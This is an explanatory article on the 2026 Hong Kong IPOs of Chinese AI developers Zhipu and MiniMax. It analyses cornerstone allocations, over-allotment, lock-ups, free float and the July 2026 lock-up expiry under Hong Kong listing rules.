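# Cornerstone investors, free float and the July 2026 lock-up expiry at Zhipu and MiniMax

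## Two Chinese AI companies and how a Hong Kong share sale works

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large AI models, the software behind chatbots and automated coding tools. Both first sold shares to the public in January 2026, on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange, and both share prices then rose to several times the offering price. Zhipu's shares sold for HK$116.20 in the offering and closed at HK$1,610 on 7 July, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). At that closing price, the 445.8 million shares Zhipu had in issue after its offering were worth about HK$718 billion.

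In May, HSBC analysts estimated that only 4% of Zhipu's shares and 5% of MiniMax's could be freely traded, as Yu and Vishnoi reported in *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*. Contracts, listing rules or Chinese law barred the owners of the rest from selling. The first large group of these bans expired on 7 and 8 July 2026.

The share prices may have reflected both what investors thought the companies would earn and the shortage of shares to buy. The more the shortage had raised prices, the more they should have fallen as more shares came on sale in July.

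### The companies

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is formally Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited and has the stock code 2513. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds, according to Cha, in *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*. Its models are called GLM. Customers can pay to use them over the internet or have Zhipu install them on their own machines, and these installations brought in 74% of revenue in 2025. State-owned enterprises are important buyers and tend to prefer systems built for them. A newer subscription for programmers had attracted 242,000 paying developers by the time of Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Revenue in 2025 was RMB724.3 million, a little over US$100 million and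 more than double the 2024 figure. Research and development cost over four times that year's revenue, and the company lost RMB4.72 billion, or RMB3.18 billion on its own adjusted measure.

MiniMax (stock code 0100) is younger than Zhipu. Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded it in Shanghai in early 2022. Its consumer products include Hailuo AI, which generates video, and Talkie and Xingye, apps for chatting with AI characters. It also sells programmers and businesses access to its M2 language models. In 2025, two thirds of its revenue came from consumer products, and 73% came from customers outside mainland China. Zhipu, by contrast, mainly serves Chinese institutions.

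MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue of US$79.0 million and a loss of US$1.87 billion, but US$1.59 billion of that loss involved no spending. Before the listing, MiniMax's investors held preferred shares, which they could convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, redeem for cash. Accounting rules classed the preferred shares as debt, so as MiniMax's valuation rose, the debt grew and the company had to book the increase as a loss. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing, which ended these losses. Excluding the US$1.59 billion, share-based pay and listing costs, the 2025 loss was US$250.9 million.

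Both businesses then grew quickly. Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 was RMB953.9 million, five times that of the same period in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Its net loss narrowed to RMB2 billion from RMB2.4 billion, Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters on 31 August. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows revenue of US$116.6 million, more than in all of 2025, and an adjusted loss that had doubled to US$293.0 million. This growth is the main alternative to scarcity as an explanation for the share prices, though investors who bought in the spring had to estimate it.

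### The two offerings

An initial public offering is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax held theirs a day apart and raised similar sums.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Shares sold, before the over-allotment option | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Money raised, before costs | HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million) | HK$4.8 billion (US$619 million) |
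| Retail demand, as a multiple of the shares first set aside | 1,159 times | over 1,830 times |
| First-day close | HK$131.50 | about HK$345 |
| First-day gain | 13.2% | 109% |

Zhipu's shares opened at HK$120 and briefly fell below the offer price before recovering, according to Zhou in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told Cha that investors at this stage preferred Chinese makers of AI hardware, whose market was easier to measure. The next day, a Friday, MiniMax more than doubled and Zhipu rose another 21%, as Yu reported in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*. Neither company makes hardware, so Tan's explanation looked incomplete.

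Even optimists in January gave valuations that were low by later standards. Douglas Kim, an analyst who publishes on the research platform Smartkarma, liked the Zhipu offering and valued the shares at HK$223 each, based on 100 times the company's sales. The price on 7 July was seven times that.

### Who gets the shares

A Hong Kong offering has two parts, called tranches. Members of the public apply for shares in the public tranche. Funds and other professional investors bid for shares in the international tranche, and the banks running the sale decide how much each bidder gets. Cornerstone investors, who are named in the prospectus, also receive shares from the international tranche, but the company guarantees them an allocation at the offer price. In return, they agree not to sell for a set period, usually six months.

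Knowledge Atlas Technology's *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), its announcement of the offer price and allotments, shows how the shares in Zhipu's sale were divided. The company first set aside 1,871,000 shares, 5% of the offer, for the public. It received about 205,000 applications for a total of about 2.17 billion shares, nearly five times the number of shares in the whole company. Under the terms of the offering, demand above 50 times the initial public tranche triggered a transfer from the international tranche, which raised the public tranche to 7,483,900 shares, or 20% of the offer.

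Most applicants still got nothing. Of the 92,859 who asked for the minimum lot of 100 shares, 4,643 won one in a ballot. The 291 applicants who each asked for the maximum of 935,500 shares, worth about HK$109 million, received 1,300 each. People who expect to get a small fraction of what they request have good reason to request far more than they want, so a subscription figure like 1,159 times exaggerates how much money investors would really have put into the shares.

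The transfer to the public reduced the international tranche to 29.9 million shares. The cornerstones' guaranteed allocation took 25.7 million of those, leaving 4.25 million for all other institutions. Of every 100 shares in the basic offer, about 69 went to cornerstones, 20 to the public and 11 to other institutions.

MiniMax also began with 5% for the public and 95% for the international tranche. Its banks received more than 460 institutional bids, and demand was more than 70 times the shares left after the cornerstones' allocation, according to PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*, which relays Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Zhipu's official multiple for its international tranche was 15.28. The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because MiniMax's divides demand by a smaller supply that excludes the shares promised to cornerstones.

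### The over-allotment option

Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares on the company's behalf, usually allocate more shares than the basic offer contains. The over-allotment option makes this safe by giving them the right to have the company issue up to 15% more shares at the offer price shortly after listing.

Suppose the underwriters allocate 115 shares in an offer of 100, so they owe 15 shares. If the market price falls below the offer price, they buy the 15 shares in the market, which settles what they owe and supports the price. If the market price rises above the offer price, they would lose money buying in the market, so they use the option and the company issues 15 new shares at the offer price. The company then raises more money, and its total number of shares increases.

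Zhipu's underwriters allocated 5,612,900 extra shares, and some buyers agreed to wait for delivery. When the price was unsteady on the first day, China International Capital Corporation, the bank responsible for steadying it, bought 722,600 shares at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20. The price soon rose too high for such purchases. The bank resold those shares by 2 February at HK$190.70 to HK$262, and two days later the underwriters used the option in full, as Knowledge Atlas Technology announced. Zhipu received another HK$632.6 million after costs, and its share count rose from 440.2 million to 445.8 million.

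MiniMax's share price gave the banks no reason to wait, and they used the whole option, for 4.38 million shares at HK$165, on the first day of trading, according to Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP (00100) Concludes Price Stabilization Period and Actions*. MiniMax had also given its banks a separate right, described in the formal notice of the offering, to enlarge the offer before trading began. This added 3.8 million shares to the initial 25.4 million, for a final total of 29.2 million.

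### Lock-up, free float and market value

An invented company with 100 shares can illustrate the remaining terms. The founders and early backers own 90 shares, and the company has just sold the other 10 to new investors at HK$10 each. Cornerstone investors bought six of those 10, and the public and other funds bought four.

A lock-up is a ban, by contract, listing rule or law, on selling certain shares until a set date. Here the cornerstones may not sell for six months, and the founders and early backers may not sell for a year. The free float is the shares that are not locked up and can be traded at a given time. While both lock-ups apply, it is four shares, which is 4% of all the company's shares but 40% of those sold in the offering. A free-float percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total it refers to.

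Market value is the last traded price multiplied by the total number of shares. At HK$10 a share, the invented company has a market value of HK$1,000. If a buyer then pays HK$15 for one of the four free shares, the market value rises to HK$1,500. The 96 locked shares account for HK$480 of that HK$500 rise, even though their owners could not have sold them at any price.

The price of the entire company includes locked shares because a lock-up restricts only when an owner may sell. Each ordinary share, locked or free, is a claim of the same size on the company's future profits. If locked shares were left out, the company would wrongly appear to become more valuable on the day a lock-up ended, merely because some of its owners could now sell.

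The weakness of market capitalisation is that it applies the price the latest buyer paid for a few shares to all the others, including those that have never been on sale. It does not measure how much investors have put into the company or how much the owners could collect if they all sold at once. For example, MiniMax was worth HK$50.4 billion at the offer price, based on figures from etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service. On the first morning of trading, the shares opened 42.67% higher, which gave a value of HK$71.9 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). The increase of HK$21.5 billion was more than four times what MiniMax raised in the entire offering.

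Some of the shares in these totals are not listed. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, gives Zhipu's first-day value as HK$57.89 billion, which is HK$131.50 a share multiplied by all 440.2 million shares. Only 49% of those were H shares, the kind that a company incorporated in mainland China lists in Hong Kong. The other 51% were not listed on any exchange. MiniMax's total likewise includes its Class B shares, which carry extra votes, belong mostly to the founder's side and make up about a quarter of the company.

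Other measures have the same weakness, including the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by a year's revenue. Yu and Vishnoi put the ratio in mid-May at about 410 for Zhipu and slightly over 600 for MiniMax, compared with 1.2 for the Hang Seng Tech Index of large technology companies listed in Hong Kong. Before trading began, Zhipu warned in its allotment announcement that so few shareholders held so much of the company that even small trades might move the price a great deal.

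### Short selling

Investors who think a share price is too high can ordinarily push it down by selling. Those who do not own the shares can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy one back for less before they have to return it. In the invented company, a short seller who sells a borrowed share at HK$15 and buys one back at HK$9 makes HK$6, minus the borrow fee. This is an annual charge for borrowing the shares, quoted as a percentage of their value. If the short seller has to buy back at HK$30 instead, the trade loses HK$15 plus the fee. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can rise.

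A lock-up stops the owners of 96 shares from selling, whatever they think of the price, and means short sellers can borrow shares only from the owners of the other four. Bush Chu, an investment manager at Aberdeen Investments, told Yu and Vishnoi that this was common after share offerings and that it delayed "the reflection of some bearish views" in prices. Buyers face no such restriction, so the most enthusiastic buyers can end up setting the price of the four free shares.

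The cornerstones' ban ends after six months. The invented company still has 100 shares and the same business, but 10 of its shares can now trade instead of four. The cornerstones can sell their six shares or lend them to somebody who will. The price won't necessarily fall, because they may prefer to keep their shares.

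## What the cornerstone investors bought and promised

Cornerstone investors bought 25.68 million shares in Zhipu's offering and about 16.5 million in MiniMax's, more than half of each offering excluding over-allotment shares. Their guaranteed allocations were valuable because most other bidders received a small fraction of the shares they requested.

### How a cornerstone agreement works

A company looks for cornerstone investors before it opens the sale to anyone else. MiniMax found its 14 through business contacts, earlier funding rounds and introductions from its banks. Each signed a contract to spend a fixed amount in US dollars, and MiniMax published the names and amounts in its prospectus on 31 December 2025. Other investors could see these commitments before placing their own orders.

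At that point MiniMax had given only a price range, HK$151 to HK$165, and the cornerstones agreed to pay whatever final price it settled on with its banks a week later. They had promised a fixed sum of money, so a higher price meant fewer shares. Their combined US$350 million would have bought 18.0 million shares at HK$151, or 71% of the basic offer of 25.4 million. At the final price of HK$165 it bought 16.5 million, or 65%.

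The cornerstones had to pay in full before trading began on 9 January, from their own resources and without financing from MiniMax. Their only advantage over other buyers was a guaranteed allocation, and they received no discount, new board seat or side agreement. They could not order more shares elsewhere in the offering. The banks could also cut every cornerstone's allocation proportionally if heavy public demand moved shares into the public tranche.

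The ban on selling lasted six months, counting the first day of trading, so MiniMax's cornerstone investors could not sell from 9 January to 8 July. The ban covered only the shares they bought under the agreement. An investor could transfer those shares to a wholly owned subsidiary, provided the subsidiary accepted the same ban.

According to the prospectus, the cornerstone investors promised not to dispose of their shares "directly or indirectly". Its summary does not separately mention lending the shares, pledging them as security for a loan or hedging them, so whether the ban covers these depends on how the full contracts define a disposal. Lending would be hard to reconcile with the promise, since someone who borrows a share normally becomes its owner and can sell it. A pledge is less clear-cut, because the lender takes the shares only if the investor fails to repay. An investor could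 also hedge without using the shares at all, by signing a contract with a bank that pays out if MiniMax's share price falls. If the agreements allowed this, a cornerstone investor could have shed much of the risk of a falling price while keeping every share it had promised to hold.

### MiniMax's 14 cornerstones

The US$350 million came to about HK$2.72 billion. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) also lists 14 investors and gives a rounded total of HK$2.7 billion. The share numbers below come from the prospectus and are based on a price of HK$165 per share and an exchange rate of HK$7.7805 to the US dollar. The percentages are of the 29.2 million shares MiniMax sold before the over-allotment option.

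| Cornerstone | Description | US$ million | Shares | % of shares sold | Already invested in MiniMax, directly or through an associate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Government investment fund | 65 | 3,065,040 | 10.5 | No |
| Aspex Master Fund | Fund with a Hong Kong manager | 35 | 1,650,400 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Boyu | Investment firm licensed in Singapore | 35 | 1,650,400 | 5.7 | Yes |
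| Janchor Funds | Two funds with a Hong Kong manager | 35 | 1,650,400 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Alisoft China | Alibaba subsidiary | 30 | 1,414,640 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Perseverance Asset Management | Fund manager, investing through its Singapore company | 25 | 1,178,860 | 4.0 | No |
| Mirae Asset Securities | South Korean investment bank | 20 | 943,080 | 3.2 | No |
| Taikang Life | Chinese life insurer | 20 | 943,080 | 3.2 | No |
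| China Universal (HK) | Hong Kong arm of a Chinese fund manager | 15 | 707,320 | 2.4 | No |
| Eastspring | Fund manager owned by the insurer Prudential plc | 15 | 707,320 | 2.4 | No |
| IDG Breyer Fund | Technology investment fund | 15 | 707,320 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Martis Fund | Private investment fund | 15 | 707,320 | 2.4 | No |
| MPC VII | Singapore investment company | 15 | 707,320 | 2.4 | Yes |
| E Fund Management | Chinese fund manager | 10 | 471,540 | 1.6 | No |
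| **Total** | | **350** | **16,504,040** | **56.5** | |

Six of MiniMax's 14 cornerstone investors were already shareholders. Together with their associates, they owned about 21% of the company before the offering, and they supplied US$165 million, or 47%, of the cornerstone money. The other eight supplied US$185 million, over a third of it from Abu Dhabi.

Some well-known cornerstone investors bought shares with their clients' money rather than their own. China Universal (HK) invested on behalf of two companies, each with an individual owner holding 30% or more. Eastspring bought for a mutual fund and a separate portfolio. Both firms chose the investment for their clients, so their participation is still some evidence of professional opinion, but weaker evidence than if they had used their own money.

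### Alibaba as shareholder and cornerstone

Before the offering, Alibaba held 38.2 million MiniMax shares, or 13.66% of the company, worth about HK$6.3 billion at the offer price. It had only 3.64% of the votes because each of the founders' Class B shares has ten votes. As a cornerstone investor, Alibaba bought another 1.4 million shares for US$30 million through its subsidiary Alisoft China.

Rule 10.04 of Hong Kong's listing rules allows an existing shareholder to buy in an initial public offering only under certain conditions, and the rules on placing shares with selected investors separately require the exchange's written consent. Without these controls, a company could favour its existing shareholders when allocating shares in a popular offering.

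Zhipu and MiniMax both listed as specialist technology companies, a category with its own chapter of the listing rules that admits some businesses whose revenue is too small for the ordinary tests. The exchange's guidance for this category lets an existing shareholder with less than 10% take part in the offering, either as a cornerstone or as an ordinary institutional buyer. Alibaba's stake in MiniMax was above that threshold. MiniMax applied for and received a waiver of Rule 10.04 and the exchange's consent, covering Alibaba and the five other cornerstones with existing links.

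Its conditions required MiniMax and the banks sponsoring the listing to confirm that these investors received no preference except the guaranteed allocation, and that their terms were substantially the same as the other cornerstone investors'. MiniMax also had to disclose the purchases in its prospectus and the allocations in its later announcement of results.

The purchase did little to preserve Alibaba's percentage of MiniMax. After MiniMax issued all its new shares, including the over-allotment shares, Alibaba's old holding alone would have been 12.2% of the company. The cornerstone shares raised that to 12.6%.

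Public float is the shares held by people unconnected with the company, and the exchange counts a holder of 10% or more as connected. Alibaba's stake was large enough to make it connected, so its cornerstone shares did not count towards MiniMax's public float. The shares of the other 13 cornerstones did. None of the 14 could sell before July, so a company can meet a public-float requirement partly with shares that cannot yet be traded.

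### Zhipu's 11 cornerstones

Zhipu began its public offering on 30 December at a single price of HK$116.20, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*. Its cornerstones included JSC International Investment Fund, Taikang Life, GF Fund Management, Hillhouse High Yield, Perseverance and WT Asset Management. Taikang Life and Perseverance backed both Zhipu and MiniMax within days, so they could profit from the listing of Chinese AI developers without choosing between the two.

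Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on the offering, put the 11 investors' total investment at over HK$2.98 billion. At HK$116.20 a share, that paid for the 25.68 million shares they received, so the transfer of shares to the public tranche did not reduce their allocation. The transferred shares all came from the other institutions, whose part of the basic offer fell by more than half.

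| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone investors | 11 | 14 |
| Amount invested | HK$2.98 billion | HK$2.72 billion |
| Shares bought | 25.68 million | 16.50 million |
| As % of the basic offer | 68.6% of 37.4 million | 65.0% of 25.4 million |
| As % after MiniMax enlarged its offer | Not applicable | 56.5% of 29.2 million |
| As % including over-allotment shares | 59.7% of 43.0 million | 49.2% of 33.6 million |
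| As % of all the company's shares | 5.8% | 5.3% |

MiniMax's cornerstone investors ended up with a smaller part of the sale mainly because the company used its right to enlarge the offer. They had committed fixed sums, so they received the same number of shares as before, and the additional shares went to other buyers.

### What the companies gained

The most practical benefit of cornerstone investors is certainty that much of the offering will sell. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* reported that MiniMax wanted to raise at least HK$3.83 billion. The cornerstones had covered 71% of that before anyone else could place an order. If stock markets had fallen in the first week of January, the banks would have needed to find buyers for only the remainder.

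In hindsight, MiniMax hardly needed this insurance, given the demand PE Insights reported from other institutions. Zhipu's case is less clear, since its shares briefly traded below the offer price. Neither company could know in December how strong demand would be, and both needed outside money to fund their losses.

Cornerstone investors can also act as an endorsement. MiniMax said in its prospectus that their participation would raise its profile and signal confidence in its business. Large investors have the staff to examine a company closely, and promising to hold shares for six months is a stronger signal than a favourable opinion because they could lose money if the price falls. An investor who expected the shares to rise quickly and then collapse would have had good reason to refuse.

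The US$185 million from investors with no earlier stake is better evidence of independent confidence than the money from existing shareholders. Existing shareholders may know the company best, but they also benefit if a successful listing raises the value of the shares they already own. Alibaba spent US$30 million on its cornerstone purchase, and a 3.7% rise in MiniMax's share price would have added as much to the value of its earlier holding. It could sensibly have spent that money to help the listing even if it thought the new shares were only fairly priced.

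### The case against cornerstones

Critics say cornerstone investors weaken price discovery, the process of finding out what investors will pay. In an ordinary sale to institutions, the banks collect bids that show how many shares each institution wants and at what price, a process called bookbuilding. Cornerstones agree in advance to accept the final price, so the larger their allocation, the fewer shares remain for institutions whose bids could change that price.

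Cornerstone investors influence the price in private, before the public offer opens. An unnamed firm that advises companies on share sales told the exchange in its *Response to the Consultation Paper titled "Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery"* (2025) that cornerstones help to set the price range. As buyers, they benefit from a low one. MiniMax's range had a ceiling of HK$165, so demand for 70 times the available shares could not push the offer price higher. Zhipu fixed its price before it took public orders, so those orders could affect only who received shares.

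MiniMax's shares closed their first day about HK$180 above the offer price. Across the 29.2 million shares sold, that difference comes to about HK$5.3 billion, more than the company had raised. This gives the critics some support because it shows that the keenest buyers would have paid more than the offer price, but it doesn't show how far cornerstones were responsible. MiniMax might not have been able to sell all 29.2 million shares at the closing price, which the shortage of tradable shares may have pushed up.

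### Limits on cornerstone allocations

The exchange proposed a limit in December 2024, as part of a package on price discovery and trading. At least half of the shares initially offered would have to go to institutions that bid through bookbuilding. The anonymous firm agreed with the aim but wanted to cap cornerstones at half instead.

The two rules differ when public demand is strong. Suppose a company sells 100 shares and has to raise the public's portion from 5 to 20. Under the exchange's proposal, the bookbuilding institutions would still be entitled to 50, so the cornerstone investors could have no more than 30. Under the firm's alternative, the cornerstones could keep 50 and the bookbuilding institutions would get 30.

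The firm argued that cutting cornerstones' allocations late in the process would be unfair, because they commit early and accept a lock-up while other buyers can sell at once. Some also need internal approval to change the size of an investment and cannot get it two days before trading starts. The firm thought this would be especially difficult for Chinese investors using the official scheme for investing abroad. E Fund, one of MiniMax's cornerstones, is approved under that scheme. These problems are real, but the firm's clients include companies planning share sales, which benefit from firm commitments. Its alternative would also have given bookbuilding less protection in the most popular offerings.

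Zhipu's basic offer gave about 69% to cornerstones and 11% to other institutions, which would have broken either rule. However, the exchange proposed to exempt specialist technology companies, and the firm supported the exemption. MiniMax's prospectus warned that such companies are difficult to value and may therefore be overvalued, which makes independent bids especially useful. But investors' doubts about value also make it harder for these companies to raise money without advance commitments.

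### Lock-ups and trading

Critics also object that cornerstones shrink the free float. The exchange proposed a minimum free float for every newly listed company, to make its shares easier to trade. The anonymous firm's *Response* opposed this, arguing that freeing more shares does not necessarily increase trading.

Its evidence covered 153 companies that had raised more than US$50 million each in Hong Kong between January 2020 and July 2024. The firm compared average daily trading in the first full month after listing with the first full month after the cornerstones' lock-up ended. Only 20 companies had more trading in the later month. The median fell from US$8.3 million a day to US$1.6 million, and the average from US$25.9 million to US$11.8 million.

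This comparison is a poor test of a lock-up's effect. A new listing attracts attention and many quick resales, so trading would probably decline over the next six months with or without cornerstones. Comparing the months just before and just after the lock-up ended would have better separated the lock-up's effect from that normal decline. The firm also measured trading in dollars, so a fall in share prices would reduce the figure even if investors traded the same number of shares. Its results show that trading seldom returns to its first-month level when a lock-up ends, but not that the locked shares had no effect on trading or prices.

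The exchange also asked whether it should keep the single six-month lock-up or let cornerstones sell in stages during that period. The firm preferred stages, which would spread out the sales that other investors were expecting. MiniMax's agreements had no such stages, so all 16.5 million of its cornerstone shares stayed locked until the same day in July.

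## How few shares could be traded before July

Zhipu and MiniMax together sold 76.6 million shares in their offerings, including the over-allotment shares, and cornerstone investors had promised not to sell 42.2 million of those until July. Nearly everyone who had owned shares before the offerings was under a similar ban. That left about 34 million of the two companies' 759 million shares available to trade.

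### HSBC's estimates

HSBC estimated the free floats and sorted the locked shares by release date in the analysis that Yu and Vishnoi reported for Bloomberg on 14 May. By its count, cornerstone investors held 6% of Zhipu, locked until 7 July, and employees and others held another 40% that they could sell from January 2027. The free float was 4%, and the other half of the company is unlisted.

Yu and Vishnoi suggested that the scarcity premium might shrink with the July expiries, which they expected to put pressure on prices and make bearish bets easier. HSBC analysts including Ritchie Sun gave a different reason. Three other Chinese AI developers, StepFun, Moonshot AI and Baichuan, were planning to list, and the analysts wrote that such offerings would "reduce the scarcity premium" for companies like MiniMax. The analysts may well have expected July to matter too, since they had worked out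 the release dates, but Yu and Vishnoi do not attribute that forecast to HSBC.

If investors were overpaying because too few Zhipu and MiniMax shares were on sale, the premium should have started to shrink when the cornerstone investors' lock-ups expired in July. If they were overpaying because there were almost no other listed AI developers to invest in, the expiries would have changed little, and the premium should have lasted until competitors listed.

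Both could be true, and Lee Shih Ta, an editor at the business news site Bamboo Works, combined them in June. Lee cited the UBS analyst Xiong Wei's point that investors worldwide had very few listed developers of language models to choose from. Lee added that the small free floats made the effect stronger.

### Rebuilding the figures

Readers can check HSBC's percentages against the companies' filings. If all pre-offering shares were locked up, the free float was the shares sold in the offering minus those the cornerstone investors bought.

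| Millions of shares | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offer, as enlarged | 37.42 | 29.20 |
| Over-allotment shares | 5.61 | 4.38 |
| Total sold | 43.03 | 33.58 |
| Cornerstones' shares | 25.68 | 16.50 |
| Free float | 17.35 | 17.07 |
| All the company's shares | 445.84 | 313.64 |
| Free float as % of all shares | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Free float as % of the listed class | 7.8% of H shares | 7.3% of Class A shares |
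| Free float as % of shares sold | 40.3% | 50.8% |

(Figures are rounded, so some columns do not add up exactly.)

The results round to HSBC's figures of 4% for Zhipu and 5% for MiniMax. They include the over-allotment shares because the underwriters of both companies used the option in full. HSBC almost certainly counted those shares too, since without them the free float would have been 2.7% for Zhipu and 4.1% for MiniMax, which round to 3% and 4%.

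All of Zhipu's older shares were locked, as assumed. In its allotment announcement, the company, formally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, listed every existing shareholder, from the founders to Tencent's investment arm. Chinese law barred them from selling any of their 402.8 million shares for 12 months after the listing.

MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so that law does not apply to it. The lock-up table in its annual report covers only holders bound by Rule 18C.14, a listing rule for specialist technology companies. These are the founders, two other executives and two groups of early investors, who hold 117.3 million shares between them. Subtracting those shares, the cornerstones' shares and the free float leaves about 163 million shares, just over half the company. The 5.4% figure is right only if the owners of these remaining shares had also agreed not to sell. If some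 were free to sell, the true float was larger. HSBC's estimate that 65% of MiniMax was locked until 8 July supports the view that they had agreed, because it is hard to reach that percentage without their shares.

### When the over-allotment shares arrived

MiniMax's free float was about 17.1 million shares from the first day. Its underwriters had borrowed 4.38 million shares from MiniMax Matrix Limited to deliver the extra shares to buyers at once, and they repaid the loan with newly issued shares, according to GMT8 Press' *MINIMAX-WP(00100): Exercising all the excess rights issue* (2026). The loan did not let MiniMax Matrix, a company associated with the founder, Yan Junjie, sell any of its shares, which are locked until January 2027.

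Zhipu's underwriters instead asked some buyers to accept late delivery of their shares. The new shares began trading on 9 February, a month after the listing, and Zhipu did not name the buyers who had agreed to the delay. If they were ordinary institutions, only 11.74 million shares could be traded in the first month. If they were cornerstone investors, who could not sell before July anyway, the free float was 17.35 million shares from the start. In either case it was 17.35 million from 9 February, minus any shares that people connected with the company had bought.

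### Why other reports give different figures

Lee wrote that only about 11.74 million Zhipu shares were freely tradable in June and that the float would "triple overnight" when the cornerstone investors' lock-up ended. That figure is the basic offer of 37.42 million shares minus the 25.68 million bought by cornerstone investors. It leaves out the 5.61 million over-allotment shares, which by then had been trading for four months.

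Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026), a report on the first day after the lock-up, appears to make the same omission. It gives the number of tradable shares after the release as 3.2 times the previous number, which matches adding the 25.68 million released shares to 11.74 million, for a total of 37.42 million. With the over-allotment shares included, the float grew from 17.35 million to 43.03 million, or 2.5 times its previous size.

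Caixin also gave the released shares as 5.76% of Zhipu. That percentage is correct for a total of 445.8 million shares, which includes the over-allotment. Caixin therefore counted the 5.61 million over-allotment shares in the company's total but not in its free float.

The correction does not change how many shares the cornerstones could sell in July, but it means the market had about 50% more shares to trade before then than the 11.74 million figure suggests. An estimate that assumes the release tripled the number of tradable shares would therefore overstate how much it should have lowered the price.

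A different definition of free float produces a much larger discrepancy. In *MiniMax Group (100 HK)*, the stockbroking analyst E Wuen Tan (2026) used Bloomberg data that put MiniMax's free float at 51.7% in early March, when every lock-up was still in force. Even if that is a percentage of Class A shares alone, it comes to 120 million shares, seven times the number in the table above. Data providers often subtract only the holdings of founders and other long-term owners, and still count shares that are temporarily locked up. That is a reasonable way to describe a company's ownership over several years, but a poor guide to how many shares investors could buy in March.

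Tan's data also mix two share totals for MiniMax. The share count of 232.5 million covers only Class A shares, but the market value of HK$257.5 billion is the price of HK$821 multiplied by all 313.6 million shares of both classes.

### The public float test

Hong Kong's rules allowed such small free floats because they set separate minimums for the public float and the free float. The exchange revised both in August 2025. A new company's public float must reach a minimum percentage that depends on the expected value of the class of shares it is listing. HKEX's *Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery and Open Market Requirements* (2025), published by the exchange's parent company, sets out the scale:

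| Expected value of the class | Minimum public float |
|---|---|
| Up to HK$6 billion | 25% |
| Over HK$6 billion, up to HK$30 billion | 15%, or the percentage worth HK$1.5 billion if that is higher |
| Over HK$30 billion | 10%, or the percentage worth HK$4.5 billion if that is higher |

Shares held by directors, their close associates or holders of 10% or more do not count as public. A ban on selling does not affect this. Tencent's investment arm, for instance, holds 1.6% of Zhipu and cannot sell any of its shares before January 2027, but they can still count as public.

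For a mainland Chinese company like Zhipu, with no shares listed elsewhere, only H shares can count towards the public float, but the float is measured as a percentage of all its shares, listed and unlisted. At the offer price of HK$116.20, the 440.2 million shares in issue at the listing were worth HK$51.2 billion. HK$4.5 billion is 8.8% of that, which is less than 10%, so the 10% minimum applied, as Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) confirms.

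Zhipu therefore needed about 44 million H shares in public hands. Its basic offer was 37.4 million, and the over-allotment shares would have raised that to only 43 million. Zhipu met the requirement because existing shareholders had converted 178.3 million unlisted shares into H shares, most of them held by outside investors. Excluding the 10 million held through employee vehicles that the chairman controls, about 206 million H shares, or 47% of the company, were in public hands. Over four fifths of these were locked up until 2027.

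MiniMax's minimum was based on its Class A shares alone. It had about 228 million of these before the over-allotment, worth HK$37.6 billion at HK$165 each. HK$4.5 billion is 12% of that, which matches the minimum stated in its annual report. MiniMax far exceeded this minimum.

### The free float test

The exchange knew that a public float could consist largely of locked shares. HKEX noted that some companies had met the old 25% public-float requirement with a free float of less than 5% of their share capital, which might leave too few shares to trade. Its main worry was manipulation, since a small supply makes it cheaper to push the price around. It therefore introduced a separate test for the shares that are both in public hands and free to sell on the day of listing. They must meet one of two conditions:

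- They make up at least 10% of the class and are worth at least HK$50 million.
- They are worth at least HK$600 million, whatever their percentage.

The test replaced an earlier one that applied only to specialist technology and biotech companies. Zhipu and MiniMax both failed the 10% condition but met the value condition.

| At the offer price, before the over-allotment | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
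| Free shares | 11.74 million | 12.69 million |
| As % of the class the rule uses | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Value | HK$1.36 billion | HK$2.09 billion |
| Shares needed to reach HK$600 million | 5.16 million | 3.64 million |
| As % of that class | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Both companies could have listed with less than half as many free shares. The HK$600 million minimum is very low for companies this large because it does not rise with a company's value. A company worth HK$6 billion needs 10% of its shares to be free to meet it, while one worth HK$60 billion needs 1%.

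Zhipu could not have listed on the terms it chose without the value condition. It would have needed 44 million free shares, all from the offering, because Chinese law had locked its existing shares. To meet that requirement and still give the cornerstones the same number of shares, Zhipu would have had to sell nearly twice as many shares as it did.

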